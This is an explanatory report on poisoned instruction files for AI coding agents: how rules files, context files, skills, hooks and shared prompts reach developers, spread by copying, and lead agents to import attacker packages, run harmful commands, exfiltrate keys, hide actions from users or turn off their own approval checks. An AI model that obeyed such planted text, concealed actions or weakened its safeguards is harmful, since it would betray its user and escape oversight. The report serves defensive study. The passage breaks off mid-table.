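# How people let poisoned instruction files into AI agents

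## What are agent instruction files, and how does a person let one in?

An agent instruction file is a text or settings file that an AI agent loads and follows while it works for someone. Software developers write these files so that they don't have to keep telling the agent a project's test command, its naming conventions or the steps of a routine job. They also use files that other developers wrote, as they do with code. A poisoned file is one that someone has written or altered to make the agent act against its user, for instance by sending the user's passwords to a stranger.

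Attackers usually get a poisoned file onto a victim's machine by combining two older kinds of attack. Social engineering deceives a person into doing something that helps the attacker. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they obtain from others. Attackers don't need a flaw in the agent itself, because following instruction files is part of its normal work.

### What an agent can do on a developer's machine

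A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that a surrounding program, called a harness, has connected to tools, so that the model's output can set off actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, gathers context, acts, checks the result, and repeats the cycle until it has finished the task. If a developer asks it to fix some failing tests, the agent may run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the previous one returned, so the text it reads along the way affects what it does next.

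Claude Code can read and edit files in the folder where the developer started it, and files elsewhere with permission. It can also run any command the developer could type, including commands that fetch data from the network or send data out. It does all this under the developer's user account, so if the developer can open a file of access keys, a command the agent runs generally can too.

How much protection a person has depends on the product and its settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs most commands, although Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Developers can turn on a sandbox, which restricts commands at the operating-system level. Interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now start in auto mode, where a second model, instead of the user, reviews most actions and blocks those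 it classes as unsafe. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same instruction file runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code.

### The kinds of file, and when an agent loads them

A rules file holds standing guidance for a coding agent. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, keep theirs in the folder .cursor/rules, and one sample in Cursor's *Rules* reads "Never modify generated files in the `dist/` or `build/` directories". Whoever writes a rule decides when it applies. Cursor can load it in every chat, load it when a file of a certain type comes up, let the model load it when its description fits the task, or wait until the user names it. In each case the text goes at the start of the model's context. An older format, a single file named .cursorrules, has had legacy status since February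 2025 but persists. For *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 of these files from 11,427 repositories (project folders with their recorded history) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The example they print begins "You are an expert in TypeScript, Node.js, React, and Tailwind" and continues with preferences about naming and style.

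A context file does a similar job for a whole project, under a fixed name that agents look for. Many agents use the name AGENTS.md, while CLAUDE.md began with Claude Code. The sample on the AGENTS.md site gives the commands for installing and testing the project, along with preferences such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". To load a context file, the user only has to start the agent in the right place. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md in the starting folder and in every folder above it at launch, and reads those in subfolders when it works on files there. If it finds no CLAUDE.md, it reads AGENTS.md by default. Cursor reads files with either name automatically. An agent may also act on the commands in a context file. According to the AGENTS.md site, it will try to run the tests listed there and fix any failures before it finishes.

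A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and several dozen products have since adopted it. A small skill for writing release notes might look like this:

```
---
name: release-notes
description: Writes release notes. Use when the user asks for a changelog.
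---
Read the commits since the last version tag.
Group them under Added, Changed and Fixed.
Run scripts/check_links.py on the finished text.
```

Agents load skills in stages, which lets a user keep many of them without filling the model's limited context window. At startup the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file. It opens the other files in the folder, or runs the scripts, only when the instructions call for them. Li and colleagues point out that whoever writes a skill also writes the description the model uses to judge relevance, and so can influence when the agent uses the skill. They also note that when the agent runs a bundled script, the model receives the script's output but not its source code.

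A prompt template is a saved request that a person calls up by name. Microsoft's *Use prompt files in VS Code* gives an example for reviewing a programming interface for common security risks and returning a prioritized list of tasks. The agent receives the text only when the user types the template's name after a slash. Microsoft will remove VS Code's support for these files by February 2027 and tells developers to convert them to skills. OpenAI's *Custom Prompts* also directs people who want to share a prompt to the skill format. A skill can load without the user typing its name, because the model can select it as relevant.

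A configuration snippet is a block of settings, and it can take effect without passing through the model. In Claude Code, a developer can add a "hook" to a settings file, which makes a shell command run at a fixed point in the agent's work. Anthropic gives harmless examples, such as showing a desktop notification when the agent is waiting for an answer or running a code formatter after each edit. The harness runs the command regardless of what the model has produced, and Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* says that hooks run locally with the user's own permissions. Since a settings file can be stored in a project folder, a hook can be copied along with the project.

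### How many projects have a context file

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census dated 16 October 2026, has the best current figures on how common these files are. It covers the 22,854 public repositories that GitHub's search returned in thirteen programming languages with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and changes within the previous 90 days. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their top folder. The share was 23.2% in the least-starred tier and 59.6% among the 89 most-starred projects. It ranged from 13.0% in C to 40.8% in TypeScript.

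| Files in the top folder | Repositories |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 2,566 |
| CLAUDE.md only | 1,052 |
| Both | 2,388 |
| Neither | 16,848 |

In 1,540 of the projects with both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md just points to AGENTS.md, so one text now often serves several agents. The median set of instructions is 818 words long, and one in ten exceeds 3,010. Nearly all contain rules. In the census's model-assisted coding, 74.0% of the directives had no stated reason, so an unexplained order in a context file is not unusual.

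Some of the text also comes from sources other than a project's own developers. Zarzycki found that 1.6% of files contained blocks written by a framework or tool, 3.4% had paragraphs that also appeared word for word in files from at least two other owners, and 17.7% showed signs that a coding agent had helped create them. The last figure is probably low, because many tools leave no such sign. The census leaves out small and dormant projects and counts files rather than the agents that read them, so we can't use it to work out how many developers have an agent working from a context file on a given day.

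### Why a model cannot firmly separate instructions from data

The harness combines everything the model works from into a single context, as text: the system prompt, the context files, the conversation, the contents of opened files and the output of commands. Li and colleagues contrast this with parameterised queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which programmers use to protect databases. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command and the user-supplied values through separate channels, so the database cannot interpret a value as part of the command. A skill has no second channel. Its author's directions and the material it draws on are both natural language, so the harness has no structural basis for acting on one but not the other.

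Harnesses give some texts more authority than others. Skill descriptions go into the system prompt, whereas Claude Code passes CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt. But this authority depends on how the model tends to respond, and Anthropic says that strict compliance with CLAUDE.md is not guaranteed. Developers who need a firm limit have to use permission settings or hooks, which the harness enforces. For the same reason, the model may break a written rule against dangerous commands or follow a stray sentence that has no authority.

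Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the familiar case, the agent encounters the text during a task. Someone asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI reading it to do something else. Agent developers can at least treat such material as suspect. Claude Code, for example, has a separate model call read most web pages and gives the main model that call's answer instead of the raw text.

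That defence does not work for a file that a person has installed as standing guidance, because the agent is supposed to follow it. A filter that removed every instruction from a skill would leave nothing useful. A defence would have to distinguish good instructions from bad ones, and the two can look alike. "Run this script before you begin" can be ordinary advice in one skill and the start of a theft in another. The distinction between text an agent meets and text a person has installed is also not firm, because the same file can be either. A stranger's AGENTS.md is an ordinary document on a website, but it becomes guidance when somebody downloads the project and starts an agent in the folder.

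### The acts by which a person admits a file

In most cases, then, a poisoned file gains its standing through something a person does. Six acts cover the common routes.

- Copying a file from a site. Cursor's documentation mentions community collections of rules, and the editor can also import every rule it finds in a GitHub repository once the user pastes in the address.
- Installing a skill from a registry, a site where people publish and find skills. Li and colleagues describe a gap between what the user approves and what the skill receives. If *A* is the set of all actions open to the agent, and *D* the smaller set that the skill declares, the user agrees to *D* but the installation grants *A*. The approval also lasts into later sessions, and it still stands if the author changes the text afterwards.
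- Merging a contribution. Teams keep context files and project rules alongside their code, so an outsider can propose a change to one. After a maintainer accepts it, the agents of everyone who fetches the new version load the changed text.
- Opening someone else's project. A developer may want only to read or test the code and may never notice that it comes with instructions. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder the first time they start it there. The question concerns the folder as a whole.
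- Pasting a prompt or a command. A pasted prompt reaches the agent as the user's own request, and by the account on the AGENTS.md site such requests override every context file. A command pasted into a terminal runs without the agent having any part in it.
- Approving a request. The agent or its harness may ask to run a command, to connect to an outside service, or to load a file from outside the project. When a project's CLAUDE.md first calls for files from elsewhere on the machine, for example, Claude Code lists them and waits for a decision. In manual mode the user can approve a command once or allow it from then on, and the second choice removes the question from later sessions as well.

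## How do shared rules and skills spread between developers?

Developers find instruction files in public collections and registries, and in each other's GitHub repositories. They usually take a plain copy with no version number or link to the original, so they seldom hear about later changes.

### Collections and registries

Cursor users share rules on cursor.directory, a community website, and through awesome-cursorrules, a GitHub repository of ready-made rule files for common programming frameworks. A developer starting a React project can copy a matching file into it.

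Skills have their own collections on GitHub. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined six that each had at least 20,000 stars and 2,000 forks (copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original repository). The counts are from 28 April 2026, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Collection | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| obra/superpowers | 172,200 | 15,000 |
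| affaan-m/everything-claude-code | 169,700 | 26,200 |
| anthropics/skills | 125,700 | 14,700 |
| ComposioHQ/awesome-claude-skills | 57,000 | 6,200 |
| mattpocock/skills | 40,000 | 2,800 |
| vercel-labs/agent-skills | 25,900 | 2,400 |

The web-hosting company Vercel launched skills.sh, a directory of skills, along with an installer that fetches a skill with one typed command. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem* lists seventeen agents for which people had already used the installer. The site ranks skills by anonymous install counts, according to its *Documentation*, and its leaderboard shows a total of 3.6 million installs for one group of skills from Microsoft's azure-skills repository. The site's measured size depends on which skills are counted. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) found 19,830 skills with at least 20 installs on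 4 March 2026, while *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses a public dump of 133,149 skills from 8,808 publishers.

SkillsMP is larger because it periodically collects skills from public repositories, whereas a skill appears on skills.sh only after somebody has added it with the installer. A listing on SkillsMP may therefore mean only that a crawler found the file. SkillsMP uses a repository's stars to estimate the popularity of its skills. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts SkillsMP at over two million listings, four times as many as six months earlier. A third registry, ClawHub, serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines.

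The fullest count of skills is in *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers divided the search by file size until each query returned all its matches. The true number is higher because the search leaves out private repositories, inactive ones and most forks.

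A few repositories supply a large share of shared skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable* (2026) describes a separate collection of 138,133 distinct skills from 20,556 repositories. One repository supplied 17,284 of them, while 47.0% of the repositories supplied exactly one each.

### How much of the supply is copied

Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, measured copying in Cursor rules by counting lines that appeared word for word in more than one repository. Their sample was 401 open-source repositories with rules files in the newer format, excluding forks and template-only repositories. They found 19,917 such lines, or 28.7% of the total. Among repositories that were not complete duplicates of another, the average share was 16.30%, but it exceeded 96% in the ten highest. The overall figure is higher partly because it gives long files more weight.

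Some of the duplicated lines came from the documentation or rules of software that the project used. The project papermark, for instance, had copied "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the developers of that package. Others came from projects with a similar design, or from template collections such as awesome-cursorrules. Instructions addressed to the model, such as the role it should adopt or the order in which it should work, steer the agent most directly, and a higher proportion of them were duplicates than of the lines describing the project. Jiang and Nam suggest that such instructions are easier to reuse elsewhere.

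Exact matching misses lines that somebody has reworded, and it counts short, generic advice that two people may have written independently. The repositories were early adopters of Cursor rules and averaged 7,064 stars, so the figures may not hold for ordinary private projects.

For skills, Destefanis and colleagues compared whole SKILL.md files, but not the other files in each skill's folder. Their 3.8 million SKILL.md files contain 1,877,981 distinct texts, and the other 50.5% are byte-for-byte repeats. Two folders with the same SKILL.md can hold different scripts, and the dataset records the other contents of only one folder for each distinct text.

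Zhu and colleagues built a detector that finds edited copies of skills as well as exact ones. It separately compares the metadata, prose, code, full text and structure of two skills, then estimates the probability that they are clones. In a test, it found 139 of 150 clone pairs and wrongly flagged 7 of 150 unrelated pairs. They then applied it, at a stricter threshold, to 137,470 skills listed on SkillsMP. Exact duplicates made up 14.6% of the skills, but 66.8% had at least one clone, and in 95.3% of clone pairs the two skills were by different authors. Accounts that republish other people's skills explain some of this, but 56.1% of skills still had a clone when the ten largest accounts were excluded.

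Developers may write similar skills independently. A poisoned skill can also share text with harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that carried the payload of a known malware campaign. Nearly all of their close matches shared only the legitimate part of the text, but three clone links kept the payload. A match with a poisoned skill is therefore a reason to inspect a file, but not proof that the file is malicious.

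### Rebuilding who copied from whom

In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) collected the git history of each SKILL.md file in the GitSkills dataset's repositories to find out which repository had a skill first, since a count taken on one day cannot show this. Git records a project's changes as dated entries called commits. Seddik counted an adoption each time a repository acquired a skill, and dated it by the first commit containing the skill or the repository's creation, whichever was later. The resulting network covers 2,193,119 adoptions in the format's first ten months.

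Git doesn't record where an added file came from, so Seddik infers the source from files that arrived together. Suppose one commit adds forty skills, and thirty of them already existed elsewhere. If a single earlier repository held at least fifteen of those thirty, Seddik treats the commit as a copy from that repository. The rule applies only to commits that add ten or more skills. Seddik counts all other additions as individual adoptions without a named source.

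Some installers record where and when they fetched a skill, so the reconstructed sources and dates could be checked for 1,534 folders. The reconstructed date fell within seven days of the installer's record in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source did hold the skill earlier in 99.1%. But the rule selects the repository that held the most of the copied skills, which was usually a large catalogue, so it matched the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases. The network is therefore good evidence of when skills spread and which repositories distribute them, but weak evidence of who wrote them.

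Most repositories (64.2%) shared no skill with any other. Among the rest, people copied whole catalogues or large bundles far more often than single skills. Being copied made a repository more likely to be copied again. In Seddik's model of how people choose a source for a bundle, the odds of choosing a repository rise with the number of its past copies to the power 1.64, so doubling that number roughly triples the odds.

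Most adopters passed a skill on to nobody, and a small number of repositories accounted for almost all the copies that Seddik could trace to a source. Seddik summarises this unevenness with a dispersion parameter, *k*, of 0.086. In the negative binomial distribution, the variance is *m* + *m*²/*k*, where *m* is the average number of onward copies, so a *k* this close to zero means that a few adopters account for most of the copying.

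GitHub stars are almost no help in identifying the repositories that others copy from most, and people can fake them. Seddik ranked repositories by stars and by how many copies others had already taken from them, using only data from before 1 April 2026. After that date, the most-copied repositories supplied 4.0 times as many new copies as the most-starred ones. A ranking based on the copy network was also better for choosing which repositories to audit for security. Most of the important sources without stars were ordinary projects rather than catalogues, so a developer who checks only the famous collections would miss them.

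A skill called web-design-guidelines reached 972 adopters over 12 generations of copying. Repositories that copied the skill from its origin form the first generation, those that copied it from them form the second, and so on. A developer in the twelfth generation who copied it from an apparently ordinary project had eleven other repositories between them and the origin. The exact route is uncertain because the reconstruction favours large catalogues, but the example shows why knowing the immediate source of a file may reveal little about its author.

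Seddik found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week, so reviewers have weeks to act before most of the copying happens.

### Why copies rarely follow their source

When the source of a copied skill later changed, only 20.9% of the copies followed. Seddik also looked at groups of repositories that held the same version of a skill in a given week. When one repository changed its copy, all the others moved to the same new version in only 11.1% of cases. Almost all of these shared updates occurred when a single owner held every copy, and having a single owner raised the odds of a shared update 3.32-fold.

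The main reason is that a copied folder has no built-in way to receive updates. A package manager, the program that installs code libraries, lists which libraries a project depends on and in which versions, and other tools can read that list and propose updates. A copied skill isn't on any such list, so its new owner has to remember the source, notice when it changes and compare the texts by hand. Somebody who copied a hundred skills in one commit is unlikely to do that for each. In a study of 690,500 cases of copied files of all kinds, only 4.25% had a pointer to the source, and 1.97% also identified its version (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026, *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*).

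He and colleagues also measured how often security fixes reach copied code. They started from file versions with publicly known flaws and found 17,314 commits that had copied one of them. In 47% of cases, the exact corrected file later appeared in the project that held the copy. In 84%, someone had changed the flawed version, though not necessarily to fix the flaw. The true rate of repair lies between these figures. Even 47% is more than twice the 20.9% that Seddik found for skills.

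The two rates measure different things, though. A known flaw in code usually has a public identifier and a severity score, which give people a reason to replace the file. Seddik counted any later edit of a skill, and many of those edits may be wording changes that nobody downstream needs. Some skill copies may also still be updated, since the median repair in He and colleagues' data took 640 days, more than twice the period Seddik covers. The comparison suggests that copied skills are worse maintained than copied code, but it doesn't show by how much.

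Gao and colleagues found similar neglect in a different population. They excluded catalogues and looked for registry skills inside real projects with at least ten stars, matching them by name and text similarity. They found 2,462 reused software-engineering skills, of which 1,841 were nearly word-for-word copies of the registry version. After adoption, 53% never changed. Of those unchanged copies, 40.2% had a registry version that had since changed. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62.3% of the copies had diverged instead of adopting the new version. The histories end on 4 May 2026, so many copies were only a few months old.

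Some originals have few updates for copies to follow. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub, all with more than three recorded changes, and found that most still received limited maintenance. Frequent updates were concentrated in a small group of complex, project-specific skills. Changes made for security reasons seldom lowered the risk reported by a scanner, so even a copy that follows its source may not become safer.

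If somebody finds a poisoned skill and its publisher deletes it, the copies stay where they are. As a rough illustration, if each copy picked up changes from its immediate source with a probability of 0.209, independently of the others, a correction would reach about 4% of the copies two steps from the original and 1% of those three steps away. In practice, some people will go straight to the original. The same lack of updates limits an attacker who takes over a popular source. The attacker reaches everyone who copies the skill from then on, but only a minority of those who already have it.

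### What developers change when they adapt a skill

Most changes developers make when they adopt a skill are modest. Gao and colleagues examined 188 skills that developers had altered at that point. Developers had changed the layout and structure in 48.9% of them and the bundled files in 28.2%, often to remove files they didn't need. Other edits fitted the skill to the project. In one skill for Android apps, a developer replaced the name of a code library with the name of the one the project used.

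Developers changed the rules on how the agent should deal with its user in only 1.6% of the skills they altered, and the instructions for handling failures in 5.9%. A line that tells the agent when to ask for permission, or what to keep from the user, would therefore probably remain after a developer adapted the skill. However, developers often deleted licences and authorship claims, which are among the few clues to where a skill came from.

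Wu and colleagues studied how developers adapted skills in forks of the six large collections. Of 67,264 forks, only 6,516 showed any activity more than five minutes after their creation. In these active forks, the researchers identified 1,126 cases of a developer adapting an existing skill. The most common change, in 18.2% of cases, was to the metadata, usually the description that determines when an agent loads the skill. Developers also added steps to the procedure (17.8%), rules for choosing between options (15.1%) and firm requirements or prohibitions (14.6%). One collection supplied 61.6% of the cases, so the exact percentages may reflect its users' habits.

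In 18.6% of the adaptations, a developer had added text that matched a list of security-sensitive patterns, most often references to files that may hold passwords or keys. Of the matching lines, 73.1% were in SKILL.md or the accompanying documents and 18.1% were in scripts, so a reviewer who reads only the code would miss most of them. When Seddik compared adapted skills with the exact versions their owners had copied, most of the sensitive lines had replaced earlier content of the same kind, so adding such a line didn't necessarily make a skill more dangerous.

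Seddik found that modified copies gained the ability to run commands more often than they lost it. The increase came from people switching to a version of the skill that somebody else had already changed, since the owners' own edits added and removed such abilities about equally often. A developer who replaces a familiar skill with a newer copy may therefore be giving the agent instructions to run commands that were not in the old one.

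Skills with high-risk capabilities reached 28.6% of repositories, less than the 41.1% expected by chance. Seddik's flags cover skills that bundle executable files, approve tools in advance or tell the agent to take risky actions, though they miss some of these skills. The flags are based on what a skill makes possible, not what its author intended, so a legitimate skill for deploying a website can get the same flag as one that steals passwords.

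## How does a poisoned file turn into harm?

Once an agent loads a poisoned file, the file can cause harm by five routes. These routes differ in who takes the harmful step and how much of it the user can see. An attacker can combine several in one file.

| Route | Who or what takes the harmful step | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance biases the code | Whoever runs the finished program | Working code with an unfamiliar package name |
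| The agent follows harmful instructions | The agent, using its tools | The agent's account of its work, or a request for approval |
| A skill's script runs | The script, once the agent has started it | The result the user asked for |
| A configuration snippet takes effect | The harness | A question about trusting the folder, or nothing |
| The agent relays a request | The user | A message from the agent |

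### Guidance that changes the code an agent writes

A rules file can make an agent write harmful code even if the agent never runs a dangerous command itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tested an attack that replaces a well-known code library with one the attacker controls. The attacker adds a passage to an ordinary rules file and shares the file, then uploads a package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which Python programmers install libraries. When a developer who has downloaded the file asks for a program, the agent writes one that imports the attacker's package. The program works because the package offers the same functions as the original library, and the only visible sign in the code is a slightly different package name. The attacker's code runs when somebody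 runs the program, possibly on a colleague's machine or a company server.

The researchers used harmless substitutes that printed a message, hosted on a private copy of PyPI. In the main test, an open-source agent called OpenHands worked with five downloadable models on tasks that needed one of five common packages. The table gives each model's average over the packages. The middle column covers tasks where the agent would otherwise have imported the real package, and the right-hand column covers those where its program would also have run correctly.

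| Model | Agent imported the attacker's package | Program ran and set off the attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Devstral-Small-2-24B | 68.5% | 63.4% |
| GLM4.7-Flash-30B | 84.0% | 74.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 93.6% | 85.7% |
| All five | 79.3% | 67.7% |

To reach these rates, the researchers used an automated search that rewrote the passage over 20 rounds, with a language model working out why earlier versions had failed. A hand-written passage that combined known tricks got the package imported in only 15.0% of cases. The researchers also turned off the agent's confirmation steps and, in the main test, tuned the passage for the same agent and model they attacked. They report that tuned passages also worked on other agents and models, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the victim uses.

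### Instructions that the agent carries out itself

A poisoned file can also tell the agent to run a harmful command or send data away while it does the user's job. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted 314 malicious instructions, one at a time, into rules files from the awesome-cursorrules collection. They then opened a matching project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and asked the agent to reorganise the code according to the rules. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods attackers have used.

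When Cursor chose the model, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that served the attacker's purpose. In a manual check, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. On the one project where the researchers compared products, the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor with automatic model choice. Commands that gathered information about the machine worked more often (91.1%) than those that sent data out (55.6%), though only nine of the instructions called for sending data out.

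The user's request made little difference to whether the attack worked. The researchers tested 20 of the instructions with five different requests, and between 15 and 19 succeeded with each, even when the request was to rewrite a project's introductory page and did not mention the rules. The attacker's framing mattered much more. When the researchers removed parts of the text that presented the command as a necessary step, successes fell to one out of 20 in one version and zero in another. The agents therefore did not run every command they read, but they often ran one when the text gave a routine-sounding reason for it.

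In one demonstration, Cursor wrote that it would search the project for access keys and send them to a server for debugging. A user reading along could have noticed, but the researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking. If an editor required approval, the user would see a request before the command ran. The researchers also used versions from mid-2025, so the rates don't describe more cautious settings or current products.

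Some harmful instructions need no command. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill with instructions to blind-copy messages to an attacker and hide this from the user. The agent could do this with the email access its user had already granted, and the user would see an ordinary email go out. A skill for the workplace chat service Slack barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Both are among 157 malicious skills that the researchers confirmed by running suspicious ones in isolated test environments.

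### Scripts that come with a skill

When a skill tells the agent to run a bundled script, the agent only has to start it. The script does whatever its author wrote, within its permissions on the machine. Since only the script's output normally reaches the model, the script can steal a file and return the expected result, which the agent then reports to the user.

One of the 157 skills, math-calculator, contained a calculation script that also opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Another was a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations. The copy's author had added three lines to the original 484 and bundled an extra script. The new lines were instructions to run the script as a backup. The user would still have received the presentation, but the script uploaded their file to an outside server.

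The harmful program can be on a remote server instead of in the skill's folder. Downloading and running such a program was the technique that Liu, Chen and colleagues found most often. This lets an attacker change the program later without altering the skill that people installed.

### Settings that act without the model

A configuration snippet can cause harm before the model produces any text, because the harness acts on the settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the two researchers, from the security company Check Point, found in Claude Code. Each flaw required the victim to download a project with a malicious settings file and start Claude Code in its folder. Anthropic has fixed all three.

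The hooks flaw concerned what a user agreed to by trusting a folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu made a project with a start-up hook that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's command. When they started Claude Code, it asked whether they trusted the files and said it might execute them "with your permission". They agreed, expecting another question before any command ran, but the calculator opened at once. Anthropic's fix in August 2025 was a clearer warning. According to GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025), the old one did not properly explain that files could run without additional confirmation. The new wording explained this behaviour but did not remove it, so safety still depends heavily on the user's answer.

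The researchers then found a way to run a command before the user had answered the trust question. A project can list tool servers, programs that connect the agent to outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Claude Code starts each server by running a command from the project's files. The new warning mentioned these commands, but a settings file in the same project could approve the servers in advance. In the test, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust question. Anthropic blocked this in September 2025. The flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-59536*, lists version 1.0.111 as fixed.

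A project's settings could expose a user's API key, the secret that gives a program access to a paid account, by replacing the address of Anthropic's servers with an attacker's. Claude Code sent requests containing the key before the user had answered whether to trust the folder, so the attacker would receive the key even if the user declined.

A stolen key could also expose other people's work, because files uploaded to an Anthropic workspace belong to the whole team. The service doesn't allow uploaded files to be downloaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download. Since December 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's consent before sending requests. The flaw affects versions before 2.0.65, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*.

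A similar problem appeared in April 2026. OSV's *Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes how an attacker could disguise a project as part of a folder the victim had already trusted. Claude Code would then run the project's hooks without asking whether the victim trusted it.

An agent can also weaken its own settings. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-62222, in which hidden text in source files could lead the assistant to edit the VS Code settings and turn on automatic approval of terminal commands. The assistant could then run commands without asking the user first.

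Attackers have used these mechanisms in published skills. One of the 157, Hooks Automation, used hooks to monitor everything the agent did and send the results to outside servers. Another, Plan Refine, redirected the agent's requests to an attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt, piece of code and business document they contained. It also replaced every Claude model with a different one and turned off the agent's permission checks.

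### Shared prompts and agent templates

A prompt template can also carry settings, as a flaw in LangSmith showed. LangSmith is LangChain's platform for building and testing applications that use language models. It includes a public library called Prompt Hub, where people share prompts and ready-configured agents. The security company Noma Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025 under the name AgentSmith.

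The Hacker News (2025), citing a report by Noma researchers Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal, describes an attack that begins when someone publishes an agent whose settings send its model requests through their own proxy, an intermediary server. When a user clicks "Try It" and enters a prompt, the prompt, any attached files and the user's OpenAI API key all pass through the attacker's server without any sign to the user. If the user copies the agent into a company workspace, the proxy setting goes with it and the leak continues. The attacker could also alter the model's answers, according to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*.

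Noma had reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. Users now see a warning when they try to copy an agent with a custom proxy, and a permanent banner on such an agent's page. Hackread reports that neither company found evidence of an actual attack. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* quotes a LangChain statement that the flaw affected only people who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts". That limits the number of possible victims, but a public prompt library is meant for trying other people's prompts.

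A warning on a web page cannot help when a program fetches the prompt through LangSmith's software library. Earlier versions of the library treated a stranger's public prompt the same as one from the developer's own organisation. The prompt could contain settings that sent the application's model requests, including its access keys, to an attacker. GitLab's *LangSmith SDK* (2026) dates the advisory on this flaw, CVE-2026-45134, to 13 May 2026. The fuller text in OSV's *LangSmith SDK* tells developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

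The library no longer fetches public prompts unless the developer turns on an option with "dangerously" in its name. This restriction does not cover prompts from the developer's own organisation. An attacker who takes over a colleague's account can still plant a poisoned prompt there, and the applications that fetch it will give no extra warning.

### Requests that the agent passes on to the user

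An attacker can also use the agent to pass a request to the user. The attacker writes in the poisoned file that the skill needs another program, a password or an access key before it can work. The agent includes this in its reply, and the user runs the installation command or supplies the secret. The request looks like an ordinary setup step in a conversation the user started. A sandbox around the agent gives little protection because it doesn't cover commands that the user runs in a separate terminal.

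Some of the text that Liu, Chen and colleagues found seems to be written for people. One publisher had released 85 skills that impersonated different brands and shared 26 identical lines. The text assured readers that they controlled their credentials and that the skill never transmitted them, while the skill installed a program from a remote server. A person might read these assurances in the file or get them from the agent. The researchers tested the skills without human participants, so their results don't show how often an agent would repeat such a message or how often a user would comply.

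### What the 157 malicious skills did

The 157 malicious skills came from 98,380 that Liu, Chen and colleagues collected from the registries SkillsMP and skills.rest in January 2026. The researchers labelled 632 separate problems in the malicious skills, about four per skill.

| Technique | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running a remote program | 159 | 25.2% |
| Steering the agent's decisions | 119 | 18.8% |
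| Collecting passwords, keys and other credentials | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding the agent's instructions or safety limits | 39 | 6.2% |
| Leaking the agent's context or other data | 35 | 5.5% |
| Seven other techniques | 82 | 13.0% |

Of the 632 problems, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in scripts and other code files, and the rest were in configuration files and other places. Most of the problems in SKILL.md didn't work by manipulating the model. Only 209 of the 632 involved techniques that the researchers class as attacks through instructions, so at least 323 of the problems in SKILL.md were of other kinds, such as a command to download and run a program that does the damage.

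Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish two main types of malicious skill. Data thieves, which made up 70.1% of the total, run a remote program without overriding the agent's instructions. Agent hijackers, at 10.2%, do the reverse. Few skills did both, as the counts below show.

| | Overrides the agent's instructions | Doesn't override them |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a remote program | 8 | 110 (data thieves) |
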